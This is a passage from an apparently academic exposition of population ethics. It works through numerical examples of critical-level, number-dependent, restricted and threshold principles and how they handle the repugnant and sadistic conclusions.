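
A hundred people at 50 have a total utility of 5,000, and their history has the same value. Ten thousand people at 5 have a total utility of 50,000, but the deduction is 10 × 9,900 = 99,000, so the value of their history is −49,000. This number-dependent principle therefore ranks the smaller population higher, whereas total utilitarianism ranks the larger one higher.

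Adding more people at 5 would not change the result, because a population in which everyone is at 5 reaches its highest value, 500, at 100 members, and each further person lowers the value by 5. But each person at 11 after the first hundred adds 1, so 4,001 people at 11 have a value of 5,001 and rank above the hundred people at 50. Renström and Spataro recount that Parfit objected to critical levels in 1984 because, if the level is too low, enough lives just above it can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which he thought was still repugnant. This objection is a reason to set the level high enough, not to set it at zero.

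A fixed level of 10 gives the two histories values of 4,000 and −50,000. This lowers the value of every history with at least 100 people by 1,000, so their order stays the same. The two principles can disagree only if at least one of the histories has fewer than 100 people. For example, 50 people at 5 rank above 20 people at 5 if the level starts at 0 (250 versus 100), but below them if it is always 10 (−250 versus −100).

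### What past births imply for present choices

The number of people who have already lived determines which critical levels can still matter. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of births up to 2022 at about 117 billion. About 55 billion of these occurred before the year 1, a period for which there is hardly any evidence about population size. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* arrives at about 93 billion from older data that start 50,000 years ago, and at more than 140 billion when it applies a cruder method to the same data.

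On any of these figures, even a critical level that stops changing only at 50 billion people has in practice already stopped. Under the gradual formula above, cₖ = 30k/(k + M), the level is still rising. With M at 100 billion, it is about 16.2 counting only births up to 2022. The Population Reference Bureau projects about 3.8 billion more births by 2050, which would raise it only to 16.4.

Our uncertainty about the number of past births matters more. With 93 billion past births the critical level is 14.5, and with 140 billion it is 17.5, so adding a person with a wellbeing of 16 improves the world on the low estimate and makes it worse on the high one. Future people whom our choice does not affect would raise the level further. For decisions about the next few decades, the level is almost fixed even under this principle, but its height depends partly on prehistoric birth rates.

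### When varying levels avoid the repugnant conclusion

From here on, we assume that no critical level is negative. The value of a history with n people equals n times the difference between their average utility and the average of the critical levels c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁. The principle avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if this average of the levels eventually stays above some positive number as n grows.

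If the average deduction per person eventually stays above 2 as the population grows, large populations in which everyone has utility 1 have a value below −1 per person. Their values fall without limit as they grow, so a small population with good enough lives ranks above all of them. If the average instead keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, then for any positive utility there are arbitrarily large populations in which the average deduction is less than half that utility. The values of these populations grow without limit, so for any population with excellent lives, some population with lives barely above neutral ranks above it.

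In their 2001 discussion paper, Blackorby and colleagues state the condition in terms of the critical levels themselves, requiring a sequence of population sizes along which the levels do not approach zero. Taken literally, this wording is too weak. Suppose the level is 1 when the population size is a power of two and 0 otherwise. The levels do not approach zero, because there is always a larger power of two. But a hundred people at utility 100 have a value of 10,000 − 7 = 9,993, while a million people at utility 0.02 have a value of 20,000 − 20 = 19,980. Each doubling of the population doubles total utility and adds only 1 to the deductions, so the repugnant conclusion follows. The condition has to apply to the running average of the levels, which is 0.00002 at a million people.

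If the levels never fall as the population grows, one positive level is enough to pass the test. All later levels are at least as high, so the running average cannot return to zero. In the opening example, the average reaches 9.9 at ten thousand people. Blackorby and colleagues consider number-dependent principles of this kind the most attractive.

### The sadistic conclusion returns

These principles avoid the repugnant conclusion, but like a positive fixed level, they can rank one miserable life above several lives worth living. Let c₀ and c₁ be 0 and all later levels 30. One person at −30 gives a value of −30. Five people at 10 have a total utility of 50, and the deductions are 0 + 0 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 90, so the value is −40, which is lower.

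Any number-dependent principle that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one, whatever critical levels it uses. If the running average of the levels stays above some positive number, then for any history of bad lives, a large enough population with positive utilities below that number has a lower value.

Blackorby and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. No population principle can satisfy the four basic axioms and utility independence, have only nonnegative critical levels, and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion. The basic axioms and utility independence leave only the generalized number-dependent principles, and the same argument applies to those with transformed utilities. Allowing negative critical levels would not remove the impossibility, because the argument doesn't depend on the sign of individual levels.

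### Principles that avoid both conclusions

Anyone who wants to avoid both conclusions and keep the basic axioms must therefore give up utility independence. Hurka suggested a way to do so in 2000. His restricted number-dampened principles follow Ng's formula when average utility is positive and total utilitarianism when it is not. This led Blackorby and colleagues to restrict their own principles in a similar way. With a parameter of 10, the restricted fixed-level principle assigns these values:

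- n × (average utility − 10) if average utility is above 10
- average utility / 10 − 1 if average utility is above 0 but not above 10
- total utility − 1 if average utility is 0 or lower

The value is always positive in the top case, above −1 and at most 0 in the middle case, and −1 or lower in the bottom case. Every history with an average above 10 therefore ranks above every history with an average between 0 and 10, and both rank above every history with a negative average.

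| History | Total utility | Fixed level of 10 | Level 0, then 10 from 100 people | Restricted, parameter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 people at 5 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −49,000 | −0.5 |
| 100 people at −30 | −3,000 | −4,000 | −3,000 | −3,001 |

Total utilitarianism ranks the future with ten thousand poor lives first, while the fixed-level and number-dependent principles rank it last, below the future with a hundred miserable lives. Only the restricted principle ranks it in the middle, where most people would probably place it.

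The drawback of the restricted principle is that it makes the well-being of the dead relevant again. In the Euclid example, with a parameter of 2, having one child is better if Euclid's utility was 10 (15 to 14), but having two is better if it was −14 (−3 to −4).

When average utility is between 0 and the parameter, the restricted principle ranks histories by average utility alone, so one person at 5.1 is better than ten billion people at 5. Blackorby and colleagues reject a restricted form of average utilitarianism because of such stark trade-offs, but their own restricted principle makes the same trade-offs in this range.

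The other problem is Arrhenius's version of the sadistic conclusion, which concerns additions to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people live at 50, and we can add either one person at −30 or nine people at 5. Average utility stays far above 10 in both cases, so the restricted principle assigns the same values as the fixed-level one, 39,960 for adding the one person and 39,955 for adding the nine, and ranks adding the miserable life as better. The restricted principles therefore guarantee only that a population of purely good lives never ranks below one of purely bad lives. Blackorby and colleagues use the phrase "priority for lives worth living" in the abstract of the published version of their paper, and it describes this narrower guarantee well.

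### Why the authors keep a fixed positive level

Blackorby and colleagues find only the restricted fixed-level principle satisfactory among those that avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, as they define them. Restricted versions with critical levels that depend on population size, like most of Hurka's, require us to say what counts as a large population, which raises the objection about carrying capacity again. If they had to choose between the restricted and ordinary fixed-level principles, they would choose the ordinary one with a positive level, because existence independence matters more to them than avoiding the sadistic conclusion.

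They give two reasons for thinking the sadistic conclusion is less bad than it looks. One is that it arises only through additions that the principle counts as bad. With a fixed level of 10, a hundred people at 5 (−500) rank far above a hundred people at −30 (−4,000). The order reverses only when the population at 5 exceeds 800, after more than 700 additions, each of which made the history worse.

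The other reason is about choosing the best history. If at least one available history has an average above the critical level, its value is positive, so the best available history also has an average above that level. Comparisons between miserable lives and barely good ones then don't affect the choice, and the restricted and ordinary principles select the same history. This reasoning works for the paper's version of the sadistic conclusion but not for Arrhenius's. In the case of the thousand people at 50, both options have a high average, and the principle still recommends adding the miserable life.

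Their practical argument is stronger. Decision makers do not know how well off the long dead were, so Blackorby and colleagues suspect that decision makers will have to act as if existence independence held, whichever principle they claim to hold. A positive critical level is then what matters in practice. In *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also defend positive levels and find significant defects in principles that avoid both the repugnant conclusion and a strong form of the sadistic conclusion.

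### Large populations in the distant future

When birth dates count, the ranking depends on when the additional people live as well as on how many there are. Suppose the critical level is 10 and the discount factor is 1/2 per period. In one history, ten people are born now and have a utility of 30 each, so the value is 10 × (30 − 10) = 200. In the other, ten people are born now and have a utility of 25 each, and a hundred more are born five periods later and have a utility of 20 each. The first generation contributes 10 × (25 − 10) = 150 and the later one 100 × (20 − 10) / 32 = 31.25, so the value is 181.25 and the history with fewer people is better. Without discounting, the history with more people is better, with a value of 1,150 against 200.

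A larger later generation can still make up for delay, as long as its members' lives are above the critical level. With 161 people in the later generation instead of 100, the larger history would be better. But each further period of delay doubles the number of people needed to make up for the same loss today, and after ten periods more than 5,000 people are needed.

Discounting also makes the length of the future nearly irrelevant if the number of births stays constant. Suppose ten people with a utility of 30 are born in every period. The generations contribute 200, 100, 50 and so on, so ten generations have a value of about 399.6, and a thousand generations still have a value below 400. The extra 990 generations therefore add less value than raising the utility of one person alive today by 1.

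Delay makes lives below the critical level less bad in the same way. Suppose a policy raises the utilities of ten people born now by 1 each but also causes a hundred people with utility −10 to be born ten periods later. Those lives would subtract 2,000 without discounting, but with a discount factor of 1/2 they subtract less than 2, so the policy improves the history.

### The critical level in a growth model

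In these examples, the number of people and their utilities are given, but in an actual economy they depend on each other, because every additional person works and consumes. Renström and Spataro apply the discounted principle with a constant critical level in a model where a planner chooses consumption, investment and the rate of population growth. The growth rate has a physical maximum, and also a minimum because some births are accidental. The discount rate must exceed the maximum growth rate, since otherwise the population could grow faster than the discount factor shrinks.

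In this model, an additional person is worth adding if her utility minus the critical level exceeds the total utility that everyone else loses. That loss is what she consumes minus what her work produces, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, which is the utility that others would get from one more unit. For example, suppose utility is the square root of consumption and everyone consumes 100 units. Each person then has a utility of 10, and the marginal utility is 0.05. An additional person who produces nothing reduces the others' total utility by 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the critical level is 0, she adds 10 and is still worth adding. If it is 6, she adds only 4, so she must produce more than 20 units to be worth adding.

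The calculation with a level of 0 gives the same result at any positive consumption, because utility rises more and more slowly as consumption grows. Renström and Spataro prove that total utilitarianism therefore always requires the population to grow as fast as physically possible. If the critical level is positive but too low, population growth also ends up at its maximum, and if it is too high, growth falls to its minimum, as it does under average utilitarianism. For levels in between, the economy reaches a steady state with an intermediate rate of population growth. A higher level within this range means slower population growth and more consumption per person, but the same amount of capital per person.

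The range depends on technology, the discount rate and the limits on growth, so the model does not show which critical level is ethically right. A person below the critical level may still be worth adding if she produces enough for others, so the level is not a strict cut-off for the planner. The model even allows lives not worth living for this reason. Renström and Spataro also suggest that critical levels might vary with a country's stage of development, which could help explain why population grows faster in poorer countries. That would be a hypothesis about how families or societies behave, and would not make the same life count differently in rich and poor countries.

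### Leaving some futures unranked

The threshold principles of Bossert and colleagues leave some pairs of histories unranked. Suppose the fixed level is 10, and one history ranks above another only if its fixed-level value is higher by at least 10 times the difference in population size. A hundred people at 50 have a value of 4,000, and ten thousand people at 5 have a value of −50,000. These values differ by 54,000, which is below the threshold of 10 × 9,900 = 99,000, so neither history ranks above the other. The ten thousand people at 5 and a hundred people at −30 are also unranked, because their values differ by only 46,000.

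Bossert and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to using every critical level from 0 to 20 at once. A history is better than another with a different population size only if it is at least as good at each of these levels. The ten thousand people at 5 rank above the hundred at 50 when the level is 0 and below them when it is 20, so the rule does not rank the two histories.

Thresholds, unlike variable levels, can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's version of the sadistic conclusion while satisfying existence independence. With a positive level, they avoid both if and only if the threshold is at least the level multiplied by the difference in population size. Under this condition, adding people with lives worth living never makes a history worse, although it often leaves the two histories unranked. A constant threshold is therefore not enough. If it were 1,000 in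 the example, sadistic rankings would return once the populations differed by more than a hundred people.

The drawback is that the principle leaves unranked many of the cases that made population ethics seem urgent. It ranks the ten thousand poor lives neither above nor below the hundred excellent ones. If everyone in the larger population has the same utility, the hundred people at 50 are better only if that utility is 0.5 or less, and the ten thousand are better only if it is at least 20.3.
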